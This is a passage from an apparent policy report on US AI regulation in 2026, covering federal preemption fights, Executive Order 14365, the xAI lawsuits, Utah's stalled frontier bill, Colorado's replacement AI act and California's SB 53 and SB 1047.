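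States could also help enforce the federal law. A state attorney general who opted in could receive developers' incident reports and sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. An administration that disliked the law could delay a state's case by filing its own and pursuing it slowly.

### Trahan's floor

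On November 19, sixteen days after the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline of a rewritten bill and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The outline would make Section 9(b) a minimum standard, so stricter state laws would remain in effect.

The rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop more AI with few people taking part. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico for these changes. Politico also reported that Obernolte had not signed on to them and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

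Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road" when he introduced the July bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. A federal floor would give up much of the uniformity he wanted, because developers would face additional rules in every state that chose to go further. Trahan has less reason to compromise than she did in the summer, when she needed a Republican partner to get a bill through a Republican House. Democrats will control the House from January. The three-year clause had also brought her significant pushback, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

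To see what the change means for the states, suppose a state requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every three months, and a company in the federal bill's large tier does business there.

The 2025 moratorium would have barred the state from enforcing its audit rule for ten years. It contained no federal audit duty, so the company would not have had to undergo any audits.

Under Section 9(b), the state still could not enforce its rule, but the company would have to undergo one federal audit a year, starting a year after enactment. The state's quarterly audits would not resume unless Congress changed the law.

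Under Trahan's floor, the company would have to undergo the state's four audits a year. If a neighboring state required an audit only every two years, the annual federal audit would replace it.

### The argument over one national standard

The industry's case relies heavily on cost. CCIA's $600 billion estimate, which Broadband Breakfast dates to November 2025, is mostly extra tax revenue, so it is mainly a forecast of economic growth. It holds only if state laws are slowing businesses' use of AI, preemption would end that slowdown, and the additional use would raise productivity.

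Even if CCIA's estimate is right, little of the saving would come from the FRONTIER Act, which was written after the estimate. The state rules most likely to slow a hospital or a bank in adopting AI govern how it is used, and Section 9(c) leaves most of those in place. At the December 1 panel, Schruers also described states that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. That may be a real difficulty for companies, but the bill expressly preserves state age-verification laws.

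A better argument for uniform frontier rules is that the state with the strictest rules on training and testing can end up setting them for everyone, because a developer usually trains one model and releases it across the country. Voters in the other 49 states have no say in those rules.

Supporters of state authority can answer that Congress has had the chance to set a national rule and has not done so. Meanwhile, states have passed laws over industry objections. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, but he signed it. At the December panel, Alan Butler of EPIC proposed a compromise in which Congress would pass a strong federal law and courts would strike down only the state rules that directly conflict with it. But companies would have to litigate some of those conflicts before they knew which rule applied.

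The two sides are close to agreement on the duties. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that disclosure, transparency and outside auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates, according to Saxena. That leaves preemption as the main thing to bargain over. The June draft paired new duties for developers with the preemption they wanted. Trahan's floor would keep the duties and withdraw most of the preemption, which makes it harder for industry to support.

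### Election money and public opinion

AI companies and their investors put large sums into the 2026 campaign. Leading the Future, a political committee that prefers a single, light national standard, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, the AI developer Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Both figures are early commitments, not the groups' total spending by November.

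Polls show that the public wants more AI regulation. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, cited by Hendrix, found that 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In an NBC exit poll, over half of respondents said that AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote. Lau and colleagues infer that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI.

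That reading is probably too strong. The NBC result combines AI with data centers, which many people oppose for local reasons such as noise and electricity prices. High prices, the Iran war and concerns about government corruption drove the election result, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. A voter who wants more regulation also may not care whether it comes from Washington or the states.

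### The votes in the new Congress

The Associated Press reported that Democrats won both houses on November 3. By December 1 they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. The new Congress begins on January 3, 2027.

If all 435 House members vote, a bill needs 218 votes, so Democrats could lose 41 of their own and still pass one. In the Senate, which is harder, Democrats have enough votes for anything that needs a simple majority, but a floor bill would need 60, so at least four Republicans would have to join even if every Democrat supported it.

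Trump could then veto the bill. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. A united Democratic Party would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The budget procedure that Republicans used in 2025 would let Democrats avoid the 60-vote requirement but not the veto. An audit duty also might not qualify for that procedure, because it has little to do with spending or revenue.

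After the election, Trump promised to veto Democratic bills, the Associated Press reported. He also told the New York Times that Democrats would "have to come to us" but that he was open to good ideas, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). Democrats therefore need his support, or that of many Republicans, to enact federal minimum standards for AI. Republicans cannot get a bill that limits how strict state AI laws can be through a Democratic House. Unless the parties strike a deal, Congress will leave the state laws in place.

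Democrats also have to settle who will write their bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority. States could pass more AI laws while Congress negotiates, because Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues.

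Republicans control both houses until January 3. In September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a combined AI package, but the rewrite has made that timetable much less likely. The other obvious way to pass preemption is to add it to the fiscal 2027 defense bill. In November the AI dispute over that bill was about exports of advanced chips to China, and Lau and colleagues mention no preemption clause in their account of it. Lawmakers were still negotiating the final text, so leaders could add one, but they would again need 60 votes in the Senate.

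## The executive branch against state AI laws

Congress had failed twice to override state AI laws when President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed federal agencies to challenge the laws in court, withhold money from states that passed them, and look for existing federal law that might displace them. A year later, there was no sign that these measures had removed any frontier AI law, although White House officials had helped stop a frontier bill in Utah.

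### What the order says

In his executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump says that 50 sets of state rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups, that some state laws push developers to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some regulate conduct outside the state. He presents the order as a stopgap until Congress passes a national standard.

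| Who must act | Task | Last known progress |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Within 30 days, create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | Created in January 2026; the department has since sued over Colorado's act and backed xAI against Minnesota |
| Commerce Department | Within 90 days, publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, including any to refer to the task force | Unpublished on April 24, six weeks late |
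| Commerce Department | Within 90 days, issue a notice denying leftover broadband money to states with laws on that list | Not announced by April 24 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Within 90 days, explain when federal consumer law preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs" | Proposed on July 1; still a proposal on November 29 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Within 90 days of Commerce's list, start considering a federal disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws | No deadline until Commerce publishes |
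| White House advisers | Recommend a federal law preempting conflicting state AI laws | Framework published on March 20 |

The Justice Department was close to its deadline, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, but the other agencies were slower. Three tasks were due on March 11. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that agencies had not completed or announced any of them.

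The delay at Commerce held up other parts of the order. A state cannot lose broadband money for an onerous law until Commerce names the law, and the FCC's 90-day period starts only when Commerce publishes its list. The law firm Baker Botts advised companies to watch how quickly the Justice Department turned Commerce's referrals into lawsuits, though the department can sue without a referral. It is unclear whether Commerce published the list. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast named the order, the March framework and the FTC's proposal as the year's main federal attempts to override state laws. The omission of Commerce's list suggests that it either had not appeared or had made little difference.

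The order's exemptions cover child safety, most rules on data centers and computing infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions limit only what the White House may propose to Congress, so the task force can still sue over a child safety law.

Alan Butler of EPIC replied within days that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". In November 2025, before Trump signed the order, 36 state attorneys general from both parties had urged Congress not to bar state AI laws. Supporters of the order can answer that it does not claim to eliminate any laws, since it directs the government to challenge them in court and asks agencies to act within existing law. The dispute therefore depends on whether existing law gives the government and its agencies enough grounds to block state laws.

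### Preemption without a new statute

California's SB 53 is a good test of the legal theories because it mainly requires disclosure, through published safety frameworks and incident reports. It took effect on January 1, 2026, three weeks after the order, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

The order tells the task force to argue that "existing Federal regulations" preempt state AI laws. But Congress has passed no statute on frontier models, so SB 53 has little to conflict with. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court said the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement preferences of federal officials. Trump's preference for light regulation therefore does not preempt SB 53 without a supporting federal law.

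The FTC has looked for legal support in Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". On July 1, 2026, it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. The law firm Steptoe explains that, under this theory, a company that deliberately steers a model's outputs away from what users reasonably expect may be deceiving them, even if it does so to obey a state law.

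A state might require the maker of a hiring tool to reduce differences in how the tool scores men and women. If the maker adjusts the scores while employers still assume that the tool ranks applicants purely by predicted performance, then on the FTC's theory the maker has deceived those employers. If federal law forbids the adjustment that the state requires, the maker cannot obey both, and federal law prevails.

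The weak point is that the maker could tell employers about the adjustment. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) describes the proposed policy as targeting outputs distorted toward "undisclosed objectives". If disclosure removes the deception, the maker can usually obey both laws.

The FTC (2026) used Colorado's AI Act as its example of a law that federal law would impliedly preempt. Colorado's governor had signed a replacement for that act seven weeks earlier.

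EPIC (2026) argued in its comments on the proposal that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, and in a summary of those comments (2026) that the agency had not shown how obeying a consumer protection law deceives anyone. The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by letting a federal agency decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. This objection is awkward for the administration, which accuses the states of interfering with AI outputs.

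Even if the FTC adopts the statement, it would have little effect on SB 53, which does not specify what developers' models should output. A policy statement also only announces how an agency reads a statute and plans to enforce it, and does not bind courts.

The FCC's task is more relevant to SB 53, because a federal reporting standard could conflict directly with California's. But the FCC can make only the rules that Congress has authorized, and its main statute concerns communication by wire and radio, which has little to do with a laboratory's plan for preventing a catastrophe. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a broad reading by the FCC is riskier. The order also asks the FCC only to consider "whether" to adopt a standard.

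### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Courts call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause, and the order's claim that state laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders" relies on it.

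The main obstacle for the administration is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small enclosures. It imports nearly all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. Pork producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa, but the Supreme Court rejected their challenge.

All nine justices rejected the argument that a state law is automatically invalid if it has large practical effects in other states. They split on the producers' other argument, that the law's burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighed its benefits to California. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. But one of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, also thought judges had no way to weigh an economic cost against a moral benefit, so the producers lost 5 to 4.

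SB 53 looks safer than the pork law. It treats developers alike wherever they are based, and the law is hard to call protectionist when several of the largest are in California. It also requires much less of out-of-state companies. Farmers had to rebuild barns or give up the California market, while a developer can train the same model as before and write documents about it.

*Ross* left some room for a challenge based on cost, and Illinois's audit requirement would support one better than California's reporting requirement would. The administration's supporters in Congress want Commerce to make that case. A letter from the office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, backs the review of how state AI laws affect interstate commerce and argues that general laws already protect consumers from many AI risks. A developer would still have to show a heavy burden, which would be harder for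 the largest developers because they already write much of what these laws require.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The order directs Commerce to flag laws that may unconstitutionally force developers to "disclose or report information", and this theory fits SB 53 best.

How strictly courts review a disclosure law depends largely on the kind of statement it requires. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a state may require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to a public interest and not unduly burdensome. Courts are usually much stricter when a law compels statements on disputed subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a state law requiring social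 media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

A developer could argue that a published framework on catastrophic risk is similar, because writing one requires the developer to take a position on how dangerous AI is and which dangers matter. California could reply that the developer is describing its own safety practices in its own words, much as a chemical company describes its emergency plans.

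SB 53's incident reporting requirement is easier to defend in court than its requirement that companies publish frameworks. Incident reports go to the state confidentially and mostly concern events, so they resemble the reports that companies file in many other industries. A court could block the framework requirement and leave incident reporting in place, in which case the law would survive but the public would learn much less from it.

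The Justice Department would also have trouble bringing this claim alone, because SB 53 compels speech from developers, not the federal government. It would probably need a developer willing to sue, and that developer might have to explain why it objects to a requirement to publish safety plans when it already publishes them.

### Conditions on federal money

The broadband money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42 billion fund that Congress created in 2021. "Non-deployment" funds are what remains after a state has paid to build its networks, and they total roughly $20 billion nationally.

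Congress can attach conditions to federal grants. *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) requires Congress to state them clearly and relate them to the purpose of the spending, and *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) bars threats to withhold so much money that states have no real choice. The spending power belongs to Congress, so an agency can add a condition only if a statute allows it. Congress did not mention state AI laws when it created BEAD, and the order applies the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

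The order tries to supply the missing connection by requiring the Commerce Department to explain how differing state AI rules threaten broadband projects and the AI services that use them. That argument might be plausible for rules on widely used AI services, but it is much harder to see how a laboratory's reports on catastrophic risk would prevent fiber construction in rural California.

The order also directs every agency to consider making discretionary grants depend on a state's AI laws. A state that already has such a law could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant runs. If California signed, its attorney general would stop enforcing SB 53 even though no court had struck it down. California is large and rich enough to refuse, but a poorer state with a similar law might find the money harder to turn down.

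### The lawsuits so far

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Justice Department had sued over California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. Broadband Breakfast's November review of the federal campaign mentions the department's suit over Colorado's act but none over those three. A federal suit over SB 53, California's best-known AI law, would have attracted a lot of attention, so the lack of reports is fairly good evidence, though not proof, that the department had not sued.

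In August, the Justice Department also filed in support of xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The law bans AI tools that turn ordinary photographs of real people into fake nude images, with civil penalties of up to $500,000. The bill passed the state Senate unanimously, and only one House member did not support it. xAI, Elon Musk's company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued three days before the ban took effect on August 1, calling it an overbroad restriction on speech.

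On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law. He found that xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm (CBS News, *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*). Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, called the ruling a defeat for the Justice Department as well.

It lasted four weeks. On October 2, the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

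Because the judges did not explain their order, it shows little about how they view the First Amendment, and it does not bind the courts that would hear challenges to the California, New York or Illinois laws. Even a final win for xAI would not settle whether SB 53 survives, because Minnesota's law restricts what a tool may produce, while SB 53 requires a company to publish information.

The case shows that the order's child safety exemption does little to restrain the Justice Department, which backed xAI even though Minnesota said it passed the ban partly to fight child sexual abuse material. It also shows how quickly a court can suspend a law that nearly every legislator supported.

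### Utah's HB 286

The White House tried to stop Utah's HB 286 before it became law. The frontier bill, by the Republican Doug Fiefia, closely resembled SB 53 and used the same 10²⁶ threshold. Its heaviest duties fell on developers earning at least $500 million a year, which would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. Whistleblowers could have sued, and popular chatbots that minors were likely to use would have needed a child protection plan.

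On January 27, 2026, a Utah House committee backed an amended version of HB 286 by 8 to 0, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On February 12, the White House sent the state Senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). It called HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gave no legal grounds.

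The bill never left the House, according to the list of legislative actions in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), which comes from a bill-tracking service. The House "circled" the bill on February 5, setting it aside without a vote. It sent the bill to the Rules Committee on March 3 and killed it on March 6 by striking the enacting clause. Other accounts differ. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill died in the Senate, and Keith wrote that Fiefia withdrew it. The list includes no formal withdrawal, though Fiefia may have stopped pushing for a vote.

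The mention of the Senate may come from confusion with another of Fiefia's bills, on companion chatbots. According to PRIA (2026), that bill passed the House 68 to 1 and failed in the Senate 12 to 15 on March 5.

The White House memo cannot explain the bill's first delay, because the House set the bill aside a week before the memo. The tracker and FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), another tracker, give the same date for the House's action. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) instead places the memo a few days before the House acted.

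Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on February 15, citing a source, that White House officials had spoken with Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks and urged him to stop. One official reportedly told him that no change would satisfy the White House.

Utah's Republican legislative leaders also had their own objections to states regulating how companies develop AI, according to Cabrera (2026) in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concerns about state law touching on national security. Governor Spencer Cox disagreed with the White House and said that regulation "should be left to the states", according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). The White House probably helped keep the bill from a vote, but the bill might have struggled anyway.

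After opposing the White House, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary on June 23 by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he is now a senator-elect. He had made AI regulation a centerpiece of his campaign, but one local primary cannot show how many people voted for him because of it.

### Whether pressure has done more than law

Pressure on legislators has probably stopped more AI rules than the order's legal tools have. AI bills also stalled in Louisiana and Missouri because of resistance from the administration, according to AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). Colorado's legislature replaced its act before any court ruled on the Justice Department's suit, so the suit may also have worked partly as pressure. A memo takes much less work than a lawsuit, because the White House did not have to give Utah a legal argument or defend one before a judge.

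But this pressure works best on Republican legislators considering bills that have not yet passed. The strongest frontier laws are in states run by Democrats, who have little reason to protect Trump's AI agenda. Even some Republicans have resisted. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis put AI on the agenda of a special legislative session after an earlier bill failed. Minnesota's nearly unanimous vote came after the executive order, as did many of the other state laws that ABC News reported in June.

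The November elections strengthened the states' position. Democrats won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues, which probably gives the administration fewer allies among the officials who defend state laws in court. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session, this time as a state senator.

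## Colorado's AI Act, replaced before it took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, regulated AI used in decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and similar matters, whatever the size of the model. It was not a frontier-model law, but it matters here because it was the strictest general AI statute a US state had passed, and no company ever had to obey it. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024. On May 14, 2026, he signed a law repealing and replacing it, 47 days before it was due to take effect.

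### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them, to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The bill used that term for unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. It covered systems that made a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or were a substantial factor in one.

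Suppose a Denver employer with 200 staff uses a software company's tool to rank job applicants. The original act would have required the software company to give the employer documents on the tool's training data, its limitations and how the company had tested it for discrimination. The company would also have had to publish a summary of how it managed that risk.

The employer's duties were heavier. It would have had to run a risk management program, assess the tool's impact every year and after any major change, and tell applicants about the tool before using it. A rejected applicant could have asked for the main reasons, corrected wrong personal data and appealed, with human review if technically feasible. If the employer discovered that the tool had caused discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general, the only official who could enforce the act.

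Employers with fewer than 50 full-time staff could skip the risk program and impact assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the tool on their own data. They still owed applicants reasonable care, notices and appeals.

### A reluctant signature

Sponsors introduced the bill on April 10, 2024, and both houses had approved it by May 8, with a House vote of 41 to 22, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Some industry groups urged Governor Polis to reject it. He signed it "with reservations" and asked industry leaders and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the law took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said his signing statement "sounded more like a veto".

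The act was originally due to take effect on February 1, 2026, more than 20 months after Polis signed it. That delay helps explain why he signed, as he had told reporters it would "leave ample time for any improvements" (The Colorado Sun, 2024). Within a month of the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senator Robert Rodriguez, the act's lead Senate sponsor, had publicly committed to revising it.

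Lawmakers failed to agree on a revision in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that Polis called partly for that purpose, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). But the special session did move the act's start date to June 30, 2026, which gave lawmakers one more regular session to change it.

### xAI and the Justice Department sue

On April 9, 2026, xAI asked a federal court in Denver to block the act. The company argued that the act would force it to change Grok's answers, that Colorado was regulating business outside its borders, that terms such as "reasonable care" were too vague, and that the act treated people differently by race and other traits (National Law Review, 2026).

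xAI said that complying would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model". Colorado had a fairly good answer to this. A developer's duty of care covered only risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses", and the act excluded general chatbots with suitable usage policies unless they played a substantial part in a consequential decision.

The Justice Department joined the case on April 24 with two claims under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. It argued that a company worried about unequal results would adjust its system by race or sex, which is itself discrimination. It also challenged an exemption for AI used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Colorado could answer the first claim by pointing out that the act covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact. The exemption was harder to defend because it expressly allowed some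 tools to favor particular groups.

The court did not decide these questions before the legislature replaced the act. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court issued a temporary restraining order against enforcement on April 27. *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (Jones Walker, 2026), a law firm's guide, describes an order that the parties jointly requested, probably the same one. If so, the state had agreed to delay enforcement, and the order is not evidence that the judge thought the act unconstitutional.

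### The old law and the new one

Lawmakers introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. It passed the Senate on May 7 and the House on May 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The table compares the 2024 act with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Education, jobs, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance, legal services | Mostly the same, without legal services and with broad health care exemptions |
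| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped; older discrimination laws still apply |
| Risk management program | Deployers | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Deployers, every year and after major changes | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers, within 90 days | Dropped |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Uses, training data, limitations and discrimination testing | Uses, training data, limitations and instructions for human review |
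| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, and how the AI contributed | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the tool's role |
| Correction and human review | Correction of data; human review if technically feasible | Correction of data; human review if commercially reasonable |
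| Fixing violations | A defense for companies that found and fixed problems and followed a recognized risk framework | Usually 60 days to fix a violation after a warning, until 2030 |
| Start date | February 1, 2026, later June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The replacement is stricter in a few places. It specifies that human review must be done by a trained person who has the power to overturn the decision and who looks at the evidence rather than simply accepting the tool's output. It also sets out how courts should divide fault between developer and deployer in a discrimination suit under existing law. It voids most contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination, such as a clause in a software company's sales contract that would leave the Denver employer paying for the software company's share of the fault.

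### Why the legislature replaced it

Business opposition to the act has the longest record. A week after the 2024 signing, a coalition speaking for "thousands of companies in Colorado" told Polis that the act would harm firms large and small, in a letter published by AFSA, a lenders' trade group (*SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis*, 2024). Unlike a frontier law, which applies to only a few laboratories, the act would have applied to employers, banks, landlords and hospitals across the state. Almost every legislator would have had constituents who had to comply.

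At the Senate hearing on May 5, 2026, the Colorado Technology Association, the state's hospital association and a group of school executives testified for the replacement, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026). Hospitals and schools stood to gain from the new law because it exempts most hospital decisions other than those about employment and lets schools use many of their existing procedures for student records.

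Estimates of the act's cost are much less certain than the opposition to it, because no company ever had to comply. The 2024 act already excused many small employers from its most expensive paperwork, but the Justice Department still told the court that it would "disproportionately burden small businesses and start-ups" (Prentzel, 2026, *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI*).

Polis's doubts about the act also mattered. He asked for changes when he signed it, called a special session partly to get them, and supported the ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, which Weiser opposed. He wanted changes in 2025, but the legislature gave him only a delay. His support made a replacement possible once lawmakers agreed on one.

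Lawmakers had been trying to change the act since 2024, before the lawsuit, but the lawsuit probably helped them pass a replacement. Until late April, a legislator who liked the 2024 act could block any replacement and let the act take effect on June 30. After the court order, blocking the replacement would have preserved an act that the attorney general could not yet enforce. The replacement also removed many of the provisions that xAI had challenged, which EPIC said might make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

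There is less evidence that federal pressure other than the lawsuit had an effect. Trump's December 2025 executive order criticized the Colorado act, but the state's Democratic majority had little reason to please him. At the signing, Rodriguez blamed the first law's troubles on his own ambition. He said that "it was pretty aggressive" and that he was "maybe a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). As a sponsor, he might not want to credit a lawsuit or Trump, but his explanation fits the two years of attempts to revise the law.

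The long delay between the act's passage and its start date gave all of these pressures time to work. It also meant that no rejected applicant had yet used the right to appeal and no company had yet paid for an impact assessment, so few people had anything concrete to lose from repeal. A shorter delay might not have saved the act, though, because Polis had said the delay made him comfortable with the bill, and he might have vetoed one that started sooner.

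The record therefore suggests that the act was most likely replaced mainly because of business opposition and Polis's doubts, and that the long delay before it was due to take effect gave them time to succeed. The lawsuit probably helped determine the timing.

### Repair or retreat

The case that lawmakers repaired an unworkable law rests partly on who supported the change. Rodriguez sponsored both laws, and the 2024 act's two lead House sponsors, Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, also put their names to the replacement, as did several Republicans. At the May hearing, the ACLU of Colorado and a disability rights coalition testified in favor, and the official summary lists no witness as opposed. The committee approved the bill 5 to 0.

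Supporters could also point to problems in the 2024 text. That text counted AI as a "substantial factor" if it assisted in a decision and was capable of altering the outcome, which could cover much ordinary office software. The replacement requires that the AI's output affected the outcome and was more than a trivial factor. It also puts more weight on rights that a rejected applicant can use than on internal paperwork the applicant would probably never see.

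The bill had broad support at the hearing, but Consumer Reports, two labor groups, the research institute Data & Society and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments. The summary does not give anyone's reasons. Some civil rights groups may have supported the bill because they thought it was good, and others because they feared another delay or a weaker bill.

EPIC's objections included the loss of the duty of care and the impact assessments. Those requirements would matter if, for example, the hiring tool rejected qualified women over 50 twice as often as equally qualified men. Under the new law, a rejected woman can learn that the employer used the tool, correct mistakes in her data and ask a person to reconsider. But she sees only her own case, and the tool may have used accurate data about her. Someone would have to compare many applicants to find the pattern, and the new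 law does not require that.

She could still sue under Colorado's older discrimination law, but she would have to find the evidence herself. The 2024 act would have required the employer to look for the pattern every year and allowed the attorney general to demand its impact assessments. This would have helped her only indirectly, because the assessments were exempt from the state's public records law.

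Both readings are partly right. The 2024 definition probably covered too much, and some firms would have struggled to comply. But lawmakers could have narrowed the definition and kept the yearly checks for large employers. They removed the checks for everyone, so EPIC has the better argument on preventing discrimination. Neither side can show how well the 2024 act would have worked, because it never took effect.

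### Whether the replacement will start on time

The replacement may also change before companies have to follow it. Weiser must adopt detailed rules by January 1, 2027, and his August draft would restore some of what the legislature removed. The draft would require a company to give a rejected person the principal reasons for the decision, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). The 2024 act had required this, but the new statute requires only a description of the decision and the tool's role.

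Business groups have again asked for more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) proposed on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that companies get at least twelve months to comply after the rules are final. Weiser's October draft kept the January date, but his office said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that this statement would not bind future enforcement decisions. Weiser leaves office in January, so his successor will make most of those decisions. EPIC and other consumer groups asked for stronger rules in the same round of comments.

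xAI's case was still pending in late October, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026), and Jones Walker warned that the court might determine when the attorney general could begin enforcing the new law. Even without the lawsuit, the state has planned for little enforcement. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, on the assumption that it would need the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time employee. The attorney general must report enforcement figures to the legislature each January from 2028, but that requirement expires on January 1, 2030, after only two reports.

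## Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

Unlike Colorado's act, California's SB 53 took effect on schedule, on January 1, 2026, and its requirements have not changed since Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. A year before signing it, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. New York and Illinois later copied most of SB 53's design and added duties of their own.

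### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, as well as expensive modified versions. Developers would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant, roughly, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

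The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and made companies that rent out large computing clusters verify their customers' identities. The governor and the legislature would have appointed a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation.

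The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Most large developers and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. The Chamber said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and put the state's position as a global hub at risk.

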